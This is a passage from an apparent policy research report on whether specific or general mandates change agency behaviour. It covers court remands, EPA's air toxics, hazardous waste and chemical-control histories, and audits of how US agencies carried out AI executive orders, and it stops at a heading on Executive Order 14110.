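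Glicksman and Hammond suspect that, without a specific and enforceable order, an agency has almost as much freedom after losing in court as it had before. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and one of their examples shows that it matters which part of an order is specific. Campaigners petitioned the EPA in 2007 to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos. A court refused to force an answer while the agency had a "concrete timeline" for giving one by February 2014. The agency missed that date and several later ones, and the court eventually ordered it to make a final decision by March 2017, without specifying what the decision should be. The EPA, under a new president, met the deadline by refusing the ban.

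### How often a remand changes anything

Spriggs studied only the Supreme Court, but the lower federal courts send agencies far more cases. In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) asked whether a court's ruling controls what the agency does next, which they thought most teachers of administrative law took for granted. Elliott had reported the main result a year earlier in a discussion published as *Administrative Law Symposium* (Pierce, Elliott and colleagues, 1989). Agencies reassessed the matter and made a major change in about 35 to 40% of remanded cases, a good deal more than he had expected. He and Schuck looked for other explanations for the reversals and found none.

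Elliott's figure of 35 to 40% is a rough baseline for what remands achieve regardless of their wording, since he did not sort the cases by how specific the court had been. It is not a compliance rate, because courts often remand when an agency has explained its policy badly, and an agency that keeps the policy but explains it better has done what the court asked.

He and Schuck planned to compare agencies' responses to courts with the EPA's responses to its own science advisory board. They expected the scientists to have more influence because they could examine the agency's calculations more closely and credibly than judges. If they were right, an agency's response depends on who gives the instruction as well as how specific it is.

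Cass Sunstein, another member of the panel, objected that remands were the wrong cases to study. Most agency decisions never reach a court, and he argued that officials make them with earlier rulings in mind. In his view, a Supreme Court decision on workplace exposure to benzene had influenced the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration as well as the safety agency that lost the case. Elliott doubted that anyone knew these effects to be large. He said it was "very hard to study" whether the prospect of judicial review changes an agency's conclusions. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, since legislators write statutes mainly to influence conduct that never comes before a judge.

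Walker and Saywell (2019), in *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law*, used freedom of information requests to obtain the government's later decisions in 213 immigration cases that federal appeals courts had sent back. The immigrant won at least some of the relief originally sought in 108 cases (51%) and lost in 44 (21%). The rest were hard to classify, often because officials had closed the case. The Board of Immigration Appeals discussed the court's reasons in 168 decisions, at length in 50. Half the cases took more than 1.6 years, and the slowest took 9.2 years.

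Winning and losing are clearer outcomes than "major change", but Walker and Saywell did not code how specific each court order was either. Their closest measures were of ways courts keep control of a case, such as keeping jurisdiction so that the case returns to the same judges. Judges did this in five cases. The immigrant won relief in three of them, and the five took slightly longer on average than the other cases, though only because of one very long case. Five cases are too few to support a conclusion. Walker and Saywell also guessed that judges keep jurisdiction because a case is complicated, so even a clear difference might not have been an effect of the judges' supervision.

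Walker had separately interviewed officials at a dozen agencies about their appeals bodies. Most bodies paid close attention to remands and sometimes issued guidance or retrained staff in response. But even an order that is specific about one person's case can leave it unclear how to decide others, so the bodies also had to choose how broadly to read each order, and whether to follow a regional court's ruling nationwide or only in that court's region.

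### Clear and vague orders from the Inter-American Court

The most detailed statistical evidence on wording comes from outside the United States. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights hears cases against countries in the Americas that have accepted its authority. When it finds a violation, it usually orders several remedies, then publishes reports on whether the country has carried out each one. *Rational Remedies* (Staton and Romero, 2019) examines 292 remedies from 45 cases the court decided between 2005 and 2009.

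A researcher rated how clearly the court had expressed each remedy. In a case about killings in a Venezuelan prison, for example, an order to pay $75,000 for each of 37 victims was rated clear. An order to apologise publicly within six months, in the presence of senior officials, was rated somewhat clear because it did not specify how or where. An order to set up a human rights training programme for police and prison staff was rated vague. Staton and Romero combined the top two categories because they found no difference between them in the results. A second researcher, who had not seen the compliance reports, rated the remedies independently, and the two agreed reasonably well.

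| Wording of remedy | Number | Carried out | Country delayed or resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or somewhat clear | 204 | 40% | 74% |
| Vague | 85 | 14% | 96% |

Countries carried out clear remedies almost three times as often as unclear ones, but they still failed to carry out most of the clear ones. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between cases and countries, clear wording multiplied the odds of compliance by about six, which would raise a 14% chance of compliance to about 50%. After a strict correction for testing eight relationships, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The result for delay and resistance easily met that threshold.

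Much of the gap could still come from the selection problem, which Staton and Romero tested for. They classed a remedy, such as paying money or publishing the judgment, as easy if a reasonable person without policy expertise could carry it out without error. They classed criminal investigations, new laws and new programmes as hard. The court was far less likely to be clear about the hard tasks. This fits the theory that judges are vague when they don't know how to reach the result they want, but it also means that most of the vague orders were difficult to carry out.

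Their main model assumed that difficulty affected compliance only by making the court's orders vaguer. It estimated that a country had a 65% chance of carrying out an easy remedy and a 47% chance of carrying out a hard one. The paper gives two different margins of error for this gap, 1 to 44 percentage points and 5 to 33. When they let difficulty affect compliance directly as well, the estimates became 78% and 37%, and the estimated effect of clear wording shrank. They note that transferring money is easier than introducing new national programmes of police training. Part of the apparent effect of clear wording in the table therefore arises because clearly worded orders tend to require easier tasks.

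Wording does seem to explain some of the link between clarity and compliance. In a further test, Staton and Romero compared remedies only with others of the same type, such as payments with payments and investigations with investigations, and the link stayed strong. This is the best reason in any of these studies to think that wording itself has an effect. Nearly all payment orders are clear, so the test must rely on types of order in which the wording varied, such as orders to investigate crimes, about half of which were vague. In one Brazilian case the court simply told the state to investigate the facts, while in the Venezuelan case it also demanded protection for witnesses, access for the victims' families and publication of the results. Leaving out the criminal investigations, which states very rarely carry out, made no meaningful difference to the main results.

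Comparing similar orders does not remove every difference between them. Thorough documentation by lawyers and campaigners can allow a court to write a detailed order, and may also make that order easier to carry out. Time could also matter, because the researchers used the court's latest report to judge whether a remedy had been carried out, and a training programme takes longer to finish than a bank transfer.

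Judges may also write clear orders only where they expect obedience. Staton and Romero thought this unlikely because countries had openly defied the court's orders for years, and it kept issuing clear orders that countries ignored. They also found that a country's human rights record did not predict how clearly the court wrote, though it probably would have if judges were saving clear orders for cooperative governments. That evidence depends on how well a single yearly score captures each country's record. They described their results as grounds for believing that clarity has a causal effect, but recommended "a healthy degree of skepticism".

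In the same data, countries with well-run bureaucracies were much more likely to comply, whereas the number of campaign groups supporting the victims made no detectable difference. Spriggs had found that outside support mattered in the United States, so its influence may depend on the country or on how researchers measure it.

### Adarand and a ruling with no visible effect

In *Adarand Constructors v. Pena* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that federal programmes that favour firms by race must meet a strict constitutional test. Agencies had to consider race-neutral alternatives and keep any use of race narrowly tailored. Gao's conference paper *Investigating Supreme Court Impact on Federal Agency Efficiency in Procurement and Contracting* examined whether agencies responded at once. Gao measured the share of small-business spending that went to minority-owned firms at each of 31 agencies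 from 1983 to 2007, and predicted that this share would fall in 1995.

The proportion was about 11 percentage points higher in 1995 than the model would otherwise have predicted. Gao concluded that the decision had no immediate effect, while a Democratic president was associated with a higher proportion. Gao suggested that agencies did not respond partly because the Court had not said in detail what race-neutral measures should look like. The other suggested reasons were the time and cost of developing alternatives, the influence of Congress and the president, and the weakness of the groups that might have pressed agencies to comply.

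Vague wording is a plausible explanation, but this study can't test it because it covers only one decision, with no clearer ruling for comparison. Its result also depends on a single year. The Court ruled in June 1995 and the government's financial year ended in September, so agencies had about three months to change contracts they had largely planned already. Anything else unusual about 1995 would look like an effect of *Adarand*, and may be why the figure rose.

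The outcome is also a poor measure of whether agencies obeyed. The Court told agencies to justify what they did, not to spend less on minority-owned firms. An agency that studied the alternatives carefully and kept its programme could have complied fully without changing Gao's figure, much as the EPA kept its power plant policy.

The Department of Transportation did have a more exact duty. According to Gao, it is the only federal body that must divide its contracting goals into race-conscious and race-neutral parts, and its main agencies began reporting goals in that form. This fits the idea that agencies respond more exactly when their instructions are more exact. But the department had also lost the case, which concerned its own programme, so it had more reason than other agencies to expect another lawsuit.

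### From court orders to statutes

Agencies respond to court orders under conditions that few statutes share. The agency knows that the order applies to it, has the whole case file to help it work out what the judges meant, and is being watched by an opponent who has already sued once. In the cases Walker and Saywell studied, 92% of the immigrants had a lawyer when the matter went back to the government, and some cases returned to the same court. An AI developer subject to SB 53 has no such opponent, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the law.

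This could make precise wording in a statute more important, because it would have to make up for some of what the opponent does after a trial. Or it could make precise wording less important, if an exact duty is only effective when somebody is ready to complain about a breach. Spriggs's finding on amicus support is weak evidence for the second possibility.

Parties that receive court orders are also unusually reluctant to comply. A federal agency that loses in the Supreme Court has normally defended its policy through several rounds of litigation, and countries come before the Inter-American Court only after years of refusing to provide a remedy. Clear wording influences reluctant parties mainly by making defiance obvious, whereas it helps a willing company by telling it what to do, which is closer to what Kaplow had in mind. The studies of courts measure the first effect much better than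 the second, so they could be poor guides to how a willing AI company would respond to the same wording.

The US cases are old as well. Spriggs's data end in 1990. From 1984 until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that loses a dispute over a statute's meaning now has less room to return to its preferred reading, even if the ruling is vague. Papers by Gao and by Walker and Saywell use newer cases, but neither measures how specific the rulings were, so neither is a replication of Spriggs's result.

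Spriggs argued that agencies rarely defy the Supreme Court openly because the two need each other. An agency will have to defend other policies before the same justices, and it relies on courts to enforce its decisions against everyone else. An AI company has less of this kind of relationship with the courts, but it has a continuing one with the officials who enforce AI laws and the legislators who can tighten them. That may give it a similar reason to avoid obvious breaches while reading unclear duties in its own favour.

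## Histories of statutes that moved from general to specific orders

In US environmental law, Congress has several times given EPA a general instruction, lost patience, and replaced it with a detailed one on the same subject. These cases allow a comparison of general and detailed instructions that court rulings rarely do.

### Seven pollutants in twenty years

Section 112 of the 1970 Clean Air Act required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants, substances such as asbestos and benzene that can cause cancer or other serious illness. EPA also had to set emission standards for them that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect public health".

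By 1990 EPA had listed only eight hazardous air pollutants: beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, asbestos, benzene, radionuclides, arsenic and coke oven emissions. It had finished standards for all of them except coke oven emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (Garrett and Winner, 1992) reports that those standards applied only to certain sources of each pollutant and that many were in almost continuous litigation.

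The 1970 law gave EPA 180 days after listing a pollutant to propose a standard and another 180 to finalize it. But the law did not say how many pollutants to list, so EPA could avoid the deadlines by leaving a pollutant off the list. California's 15-day reporting rule had a similar weakness in the Hugging Face case.

EPA had a strong reason not to list carcinogens. It had found no level of exposure to them that was free of risk, so some environmental groups read "ample margin of safety" as requiring zero emissions. Garrett and Winner note that a zero-emissions requirement would have put many major industries out of business.

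A federal appeals court partly settled the dispute in 1987, in a case about vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic. The court held that EPA did not have to demand zero emissions, but that it first had to find the level that protected health without considering cost or feasibility. EPA could then weigh costs when deciding how much extra margin of safety to add.

The court did not say what level of risk was acceptable. For benzene, EPA considered capping the risk to the most exposed person at 1 in 10,000 or at 1 in 1,000,000, or allowing no more than one cancer death a year in total. It chose a variant of a fourth option, which was to consider all the measures together and treat 1 in 10,000 as the presumptive limit. Its models assumed that the most exposed person stood beside the plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. The broad duty did not become fairly specific until 1989.

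The wording was only one cause of the delay. Many observers thought these pollutants mainly endangered workers, whom another agency already protected. In 1989 the government published its first national inventory of toxic releases, and public pressure for regulation was growing when Congress wrote the specific law.

### The list, the timetable and the results

In 1990 Congress rewrote section 112 of the Clean Air Act and listed 190 pollutants in the law itself. One was included through a clerical error that Congress corrected the next year. Official counts range from 187 to 190 because of that correction and later changes. EPA had to identify the industries that emitted the listed pollutants and set limits based on the best available technology instead of estimates of health risk.

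For existing plants in a large industry, the limit had to be at least as strict as the average emissions of the cleanest 12%. Suppose an industry has 100 plants, and the cleanest 12 emit an average of 5 kilograms for every thousand tonnes of product. EPA could set a limit below 5 after weighing the cost, but not above it. Engineers could measure what the cleanest plants emitted, while scientists and lawyers had argued for years over what was safe.

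Congress also set deadlines. EPA had to finish standards for 40 categories of industry by November 1992, a quarter of all categories by 1994, another quarter by 1997 and the rest by 2000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the results as of April 2006 in *Clean Air Act* (2006).

| Duty under the 1990 law | Required | Done on time | Done late | Overdue | Not yet due |
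|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology standards for large sources | 158 | 4 | 154 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews of remaining health risk | 96 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 75 |
| Reviews of control technology | 96 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 75 |
| Standards for small sources | 70 | 0 | 16 | 54 | 0 |
| Vehicles and fuels | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports, guidance and other duties | 31 | 8 | 21 | 2 | 0 |

Between 1993 and 2004, EPA issued 96 standards covering all 158 categories of large source. It was up to a year late for 23 categories, one to two years late for 68 and more than two years late for 63. The seven old standards each dealt with one pollutant and the new ones with an industry, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but the increase is very large. A senior EPA official told GAO that the agency had never issued so many standards for one programme in so short a time.

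GAO reported that EPA's rules were taking more than three years on average, so standards due in two years were likely to be late from the start. To shorten the process, the agency's air office removed a duplicate step in January 1991, which saved about four months. But EPA still published its list of industries eight months late and its timetable a year late. The Congressional Research Service's July 2002 review, *Air Toxics*, shows that the timetable put only six categories in the group due in 1992, although the law called for 40.

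Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) had warned that the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one. It did produce more rules, but its effect on pollution is harder to judge. GAO's figures imply that emissions from large sources fell by about half between 1993 and 2002, from 1.9 to 0.9 million tons. Vehicle emissions also fell, by about 40%, although EPA had not finished the main vehicle rule required by the same law, so other regulations and better technology were clearly helping. GAO also found EPA's emissions data unreliable, and EPA had no estimate of how many cancers the programme had prevented.

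### Different duties in the same law

Comparing duties within the 1990 law avoids some of the problems of comparing two decades. The law also gave EPA a deadline to set standards for small sources, such as dry cleaners and body shops, and let it base them on available technology. Despite this specific wording, EPA had covered only 16 of 70 categories by 2006, more than five years after the deadline. Small sources emitted 30% of air toxics, compared with 20% for large ones, but EPA gave them low priority because it believed large sources posed the greater risk. It also lacked data on small sources, which were so scattered that EPA often didn't know where they were.

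The reviews of remaining health risk brought back the phrase "ample margin of safety". EPA had completed only five of the 21 reviews then due, and the same number of technology reviews, which did not use the phrase. EPA ran the two as a single process, so it is unclear from these figures whether the broad phrase had again slowed the agency down or the technology reviews had caused the delay.

Congress told EPA to review the list of pollutants periodically and add to it where appropriate, but set no deadline for this duty. Sixteen years later, EPA had never done such a review. It had only answered petitions from outsiders, and it told GAO that it lacked the resources to do more. EPA first added a pollutant, 1-bromopropane, in 2022.

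Power plants were another exception. Congress told EPA to study them and regulate them if this was "appropriate and necessary", the phrase at issue in the 2015 Supreme Court case described earlier. EPA decided in December 2000 that it was, then reversed itself in 2005 under a new president. It lost in court in 2008 because the 1990 law set specific conditions for taking an industry off the list. The vague order had let EPA wait, and the standards came out in 2012, eight years after the last of the 96. Electric utilities were also a powerful industry, so Congress may have been vague because the issue was contested, which is the selection problem again.

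### Hammer clauses

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 required EPA to write rules on hazardous waste by April 1978. EPA issued them between 1980 and 1983, some under court order. Congress responded in 1984 with amendments that set 76 deadlines. Eight of these had "hammers", strict defaults that would take effect automatically if EPA missed the date.

Under the most important hammer, if EPA missed the deadline for setting treatment standards for a waste, nobody could put that waste in a landfill without showing that the hazardous substances would not escape. Companies usually benefit when a rule that would restrict them is delayed, because they can carry on as before. Here, a delay would have closed landfills to them, so they had reason to want EPA to finish the standards.

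GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) reports that, as of April 1988, EPA had completed three of the four hammer duties then due and 24 of the 62 other duties whose deadlines had passed. The fourth hammer duty was to decide 150 requests to exempt particular wastes. EPA decided 147 in time, and the hammer ended the temporary exemptions for the other three.

Four cases are very few. Even if hammers made no difference, and four of the 66 duties had received them at random, EPA would have completed at least three of those four about 18% of the time.

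A better comparison comes from two groups of waste under the same law. For wastes already classed as hazardous in 1984, EPA faced the automatic ban and issued the last of its standards as the final deadline arrived in May 1990. For wastes identified later, it had six months to set standards, but EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Certain "California List" Hazardous Wastes* (1987) confirms that no ban followed if it was late. EPA missed those deadlines, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* describes the agreement that followed, which set a new schedule. The task was much the same for both groups, so the automatic ban probably mattered. But some of its success may have come from EPA moving staff away from the newer wastes.

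Congress had also set concentration limits itself for one group of wastes, such as 20 milligrams of mercury per litre. It copied them from California's rules to avoid long lawsuits over the right numbers. In July 1987 EPA set no limits of its own for the metals and cyanides in that group, and Congress's numbers took effect. But the law limited "free" cyanide, a term with no precise definition, and EPA had at first proposed to measure all cyanide instead.

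Work on duties without deadlines lagged. EPA thought about 2,500 waste facilities might be leaking, but the law set no deadline for cleaning them up, and GAO reported that the work could last until 2025. Delay could worsen the contamination. The former head of the waste office told GAO that duties with deadlines had held back those without. Her acting successor agreed that work without deadlines got less money and attention, but said its complexity had also slowed it. GAO concluded that measurable goals agreed between EPA and Congress would work better.

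### Who a default hurts

A default works only if the agency lets it take effect, or if everyone believes that it will. The 1990 Clean Air Act also set a default. If EPA was 18 months late with a standard, each affected plant had to apply to its state for an individual limit. When the 18 months ran out in May 2002, EPA had not finished standards for 56 categories. A month earlier, it had issued a rule that let plants meet the deadline by filing a short form and gave them two more years to submit the details.

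Businesses estimated that a full application would cost $10,000 to $50,000 per plant. The Congressional Research Service multiplied this by 84,000 plants to get $840 million to $4.2 billion. That is probably too high, since 84,000 was GAO's count of large sources in all 158 categories, including those that already had standards. Even a quarter of the total would have been many times the $17 million a year that EPA was spending on the standards. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued over the extension, which it considered clearly illegal. The default would have hurt plants and state officials, who had not caused the delay, so EPA had an obvious reason to spare them.

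Congress used a gentler default for food labels. Under a 1990 law, if the Food and Drug Administration missed its deadline for final rules, its proposed rules would take effect instead. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that this pushed the agency to settle key issues and strengthened it against the food industry and opponents elsewhere in the executive branch. Opponents had little to gain by delaying, because the agency's proposed rules would then have become final.

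### PCBs and unreasonable risk

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 contained both a general order and a specific one. The general clause required EPA to restrict any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, using the least burdensome restriction that gave adequate protection. Another clause covered only polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of chemicals used in electrical equipment. It required EPA to issue disposal and labelling rules by July 1977 and banned most PCB manufacture from January 1979.

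EPA issued the disposal and labelling rules in February 1978, seven months late, and rules to carry out the ban in May 1979. In 1980 a federal appeals court rejected some of the exceptions to the ban as too generous.

EPA used the general clause to restrict only four other existing chemicals or groups of chemicals in the Act's first 40 years, although more than 60,000 chemicals were on the market. Its largest attempt was a 1989 ban on most uses of asbestos, which took ten years of work. Another appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, partly because EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome option. EPA did not use the clause to ban another existing chemical until 2019.

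This is weaker evidence for specific orders than it looks, partly because PCBs were easy to ban. Monsanto, the only US producer, stopped making them in 1977, before the ban began, and their dangers were widely accepted. Besides being vague, the general clause placed a heavy burden of proof on EPA, and a specific order with the same burden might have failed too.

Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, told EPA to judge risk without considering cost, and added deadlines. EPA had six months to choose the first ten chemicals and up to three and a half years to evaluate each. It chose the ten on time and met a later deadline for choosing twenty more. It finished most of the first ten evaluations late, the last in January 2021, and had finished none of the next twenty when their extended deadline passed in June 2023. EPA blamed a lack of staff and money. In 2024 it banned chrysotile,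 the only form of asbestos that US companies still imported.

Removing the old test probably mattered more for asbestos than the deadlines, since EPA had already shown in 1989 that it was willing to issue a ban. The deadlines worked well when EPA only had to name chemicals, but badly when it had to work out how dangerous they were.

### Deadlines across the government

These cases all come from one agency, and people remember them partly because they were dramatic. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compares rules with and without deadlines across the federal government, using about two decades of entries in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules that agencies are preparing.

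Agencies finished rules sooner when the rules had deadlines. They were also more likely to issue those rules without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments, the usual procedure for federal rules. Skipping this step saves months, but the agency loses information from the people affected and runs a greater risk of losing in court. Gersen and O'Connell also pointed out that a deadline can draw effort away from work without one, as GAO had found with hazardous waste.

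The comparison does not show how much a deadline itself speeds up a rule, because the selection problem could distort the result in either direction. Congress may, for example, tend to set deadlines for rules that are already well advanced. Agencies also supply the Agenda entries, and they are not always careful.

Deadlines can speed up rules even when agencies miss most of them. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester 2024) cites data showing that agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half the total. Under three parts of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, GAO (2005) found that EPA had completed 256 of the 338 duties that had deadlines late, 162 of them by two years or less. Because EPA did complete this work, counting only the deadlines it met would understate how much of the law it implemented.

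### Money, lawsuits, politics and deference

EPA officials, state officials and environmental groups all told GAO that the air toxics programme had too little money. Its budget rose from $106 million in 2000 to $144 million in 2004, adjusted for inflation, and then fell to $113 million. Limited funding helps explain why rules were late, but not why EPA finished every standard for large sources and so few for small ones out of the same budget. GAO's budget figures start in 2000, so they can't show how much of the increase in rules after 1990 came from extra money.

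Lawsuits explain more, because when EPA missed dates under the 1990 law, outsiders sued and courts set new ones. Senior officials told GAO that these court dates largely determined the programme's agenda, and one said that the remaining duties with court deadlines were now the highest priority. Specific wording is part of this explanation, because it made the lawsuits easier to win. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that some courts routinely order an agency to act once it has missed a statutory deadline. Without a statutory deadline, most courts weigh the length of the delay, the interests it harms and the agency's other priorities, and they are reluctant to intervene.

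A deadline may therefore have much less effect if nobody can sue to enforce it. This could weaken the deadlines in presidents' executive orders on AI, since such orders normally say that outsiders cannot enforce them in court. But lawsuits can take control of priorities away from an agency. In the air toxics programme, the order of EPA's work came to depend on which deadlines somebody had sued over.

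The effect of political support is harder to separate from the effect of wording, because the same public concern that persuaded Congress to pass a detailed law in 1990 would have encouraged EPA to carry it out. But EPA took until 2004 to finish the standards for large sources, and the work continued through a change of president and party, which suggests that the law kept it going after the initial enthusiasm had faded. A later government can still undo much of this work. In 2025 Congress repealed a 2024 rule that had kept some large plants under the stricter standards even after they cut their emissions, and in 2026 EPA repealed its 2024 tightening of the limits for coal-fired power plants.

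Deference by the courts does not explain the change in 1990. *Chevron* deference, the courts' former practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of statutes, had begun six years earlier. EPA regulated few hazardous air pollutants in those six years, and the same deference was in force while it wrote the 96 standards.

### General mandates after Loper Bright

In June 2024, the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The case, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, was a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view but need not accept it just because the text is unclear. Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such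 as "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stayed within its authority and properly explained its decision.

Under this approach EPA could probably still choose a number to satisfy a phrase like "ample margin of safety", because that is a judgement about risk. But a court would decide, without deferring to EPA, whether the agency may consider cost when choosing the number, because that is a question about what the law means. Agencies will also find it harder to change their reading of a vague statute when a new president takes office.

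Another line of cases restricts general mandates further. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" before an agency takes action of great economic or political significance. Mendelson's *Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears* shows that broad statutory language has not been enough in these cases, even when it seemed to cover what the agency did. For example, the Court blocked a rule that large employers require vaccination or testing for COVID-19, although the statute referred to "occupational safety and health". The Court also treated the novelty of an agency's action as a reason for suspicion. A federal agency that used an old, general safety law to regulate AI models would be open to the same objection.

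Mendelson argues that this makes specific laws both more necessary and harder to pass, since a concrete proposal gives an industry something definite to fight. It also makes an agency that uses a general mandate boldly more likely to lose in court, while courts are still reluctant to scrutinize the delay of an agency that does nothing with one.

Specific orders fare better than general ones under *Loper Bright*. A court can see that benzene is on a list, or that a date has passed, without deferring to an agency. An agency that tries to soften a specific order, as EPA did with the Clean Air Act hammer in 2002, can no longer rely on judges to accept its reading. But *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on judicial review, so it does not control how California's courts treat the state agencies that carry out SB 53.

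Specific wording still doesn't stop companies from suing over the rules that an agency writes. Lipton (2026) proposes addressing this with hammers, which are defaults that take effect whenever the agency's rule is missing, and names AI among the subjects on which Congress should consider them. When a court blocks a rule, the result favours inaction in practice, though it can look neutral. With a hammer in place, companies would still be regulated by the default. They would then sue only if they preferred the default to the rule, so Congress would have to make the default stricter than anything the agency was likely to write.

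## Audits of how US agencies carried out AI directives

Presidents have issued much of federal AI policy as executive orders, so it mostly lacks the lawsuits that drove EPA's work on air toxics. Academics and GAO have audited several rounds of these directives, some with deadlines and some without. Most of the directives concern how agencies organise and disclose their own use of AI, not how they regulate companies.

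### Forty-five requirements

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examines whether US agencies implemented two executive orders and a statute. Executive Order 13859, from February 2019, promoted American leadership in AI. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, told agencies to use AI in a trustworthy way and to publish lists of their uses. The AI in Government Act, which Congress passed the same month, called for guidance and workforce planning. The researchers counted each instruction separately, leaving out one that was not yet due, for a total of 45. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each one.

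The requirements fall into three types. A time-boxed requirement calls for a document or result by a set date, such as a report within 90 days. An open-ended requirement calls for a document or result without a set date. An ongoing requirement also has no date and often doesn't specify a document or result, as when agencies "shall consider" something.

The paper's headline figures are inconsistent. The text reports 11 implemented requirements as 27% of 45, when the correct figure is 24%, and the summary table swaps the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings. The detailed tables in the appendix are consistent.

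| Type of requirement | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-boxed, executive orders | 7 | 3 | 12 | 22 |
| Time-boxed, statute | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Open-ended, executive orders | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Open-ended, statute | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ongoing, executive orders | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Ongoing, statute | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 12 | 7 | 26 | 45 |

Within the two orders, agencies verifiably carried out 7 of 22 dated requirements (32%) and 4 of 17 undated ones (24%). Lawrence and her co-authors note that agencies did better on requirements in the orders that set deadlines for specific deliverables. However, two more successes among the undated requirements would have reversed the gap. With the statute included, the rates are nearly equal, at 7 of 26 dated requirements (27%) and 5 of 19 undated ones (26%).

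Dates made a bigger difference to what the researchers could find out. They could determine the status of 14 of the 26 dated requirements but only 5 of the 19 undated ones. All seven confirmed failures were of dated requirements, because nobody could show that an agency had failed to "consider" something. Being easier to check therefore counted against specific duties here as well as in their favor.

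Requirements met late also counted as implemented. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a required memorandum on regulating AI about 16 months late. A White House committee was about as late with a report on cloud computing for AI research.

### Four missed dates in a statute

The AI in Government Act set deadlines for four duties, none of which had been completed by November 2022. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal employment, had until May 2021 to send Congress a plan for a new AI job category. It had until July 2022 to create the category and estimate how many AI staff each agency needed. The Office of Management and Budget had until October 2021 to issue guidance on buying and using AI, and agencies had until April 2022 to post plans for following it.

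These four failures were closer to two, because agencies could not plan to follow guidance that did not exist, and both of the personnel office's duties concerned the same job category. The statute's record is therefore too thin to show that deadlines in statutes work worse than deadlines in executive orders.

The researchers marked only one duty under the act as implemented, and it had no deadline. It required the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to set up an AI Center of Excellence. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) dates that center to fall 2019, more than a year before Congress passed the act, so the agency complied by keeping a center it already had.

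### Who had to comply

Executive Order 13859 also told some agencies to publish plans explaining what powers they had to regulate AI and how they meant to use them. Lawrence and colleagues checked 41 agencies and found that five (12%) had posted a plan by November 2022, 18 months after the deadline. The five were the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, along with EPA and the US Agency for International Development.

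Most of this duty was precise. The budget office supplied a template with set questions, named the web address where each plan should appear, and set a deadline of May 17, 2021. But the duty did not specify which agencies had to comply. The order covered "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers, as determined by the heads of a White House committee, which published no list. The researchers asked a committee member which agencies were covered and got no answer. They built their own list from Cabinet-level bodies, independent regulators and one other agency, and warned that it might be too long or too short.

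The 12% figure is therefore uncertain. If the committee had meant only ten agencies, and these included the five that published, the rate would have been 50%. Unclear coverage probably also affected what agencies did, since an agency that could not tell whether it was covered could easily assume it was not. GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) confirmed that the White House science office had never told agencies which of them the duty covered. GAO recommended that the office publish a list. The office disagreed, and GAO did not count the recommendation among those implemented by July 2025.

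The five published plans varied widely. Health and Human Services identified 10 regulatory barriers, four planned actions and 11 statutes that gave it some power over AI. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, which may have been accurate, but readers can't tell from the form whether the department had checked.

Executive Order 13960 required a much larger group of agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses by March 2022. The researchers again could not be sure which agencies the order covered, so they calculated the result for several possible groups.

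| Agencies counted | Number | Without an inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All, with sub-agencies counted separately | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| All parent agencies | 78 | 61 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees, with sub-agencies counted separately | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Parent agencies with more than 400 employees | 37 | 21 (57%) |
| Known to use AI, with sub-agencies counted separately | 49 | 23 (47%) |
| Parent agencies known to use AI | 23 | 11 (48%) |

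The order did not say whether an agency with no AI had to say so, so a missing inventory could mean that the agency had no AI or that it had not complied. The last two rows cover agencies where an earlier study had found AI projects, which avoids most of this problem. Nearly half of those agencies still had no inventory.

Vague terms also affected what agencies put in their inventories. The order defined AI broadly but exempted research and AI "embedded within common commercial products", which left officials to decide what counted. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted the facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses to check travellers entering and leaving the country, even though the agency had built a public website about the system and published six privacy assessments of it. The Department of Energy's inventory listed 45 uses from three offices,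 but a fourth office had advertised more than 60 AI projects.

GAO's 2023 audit found similar gaps. Twenty of the 23 agencies it examined reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but 15 of the 20 had left out required information or given inaccurate data. Two agencies had listed projects that they later decided were not AI. Ten of the 23 had met every AI requirement specific to them.

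### Claimed and verified completion under Executive Order 14110

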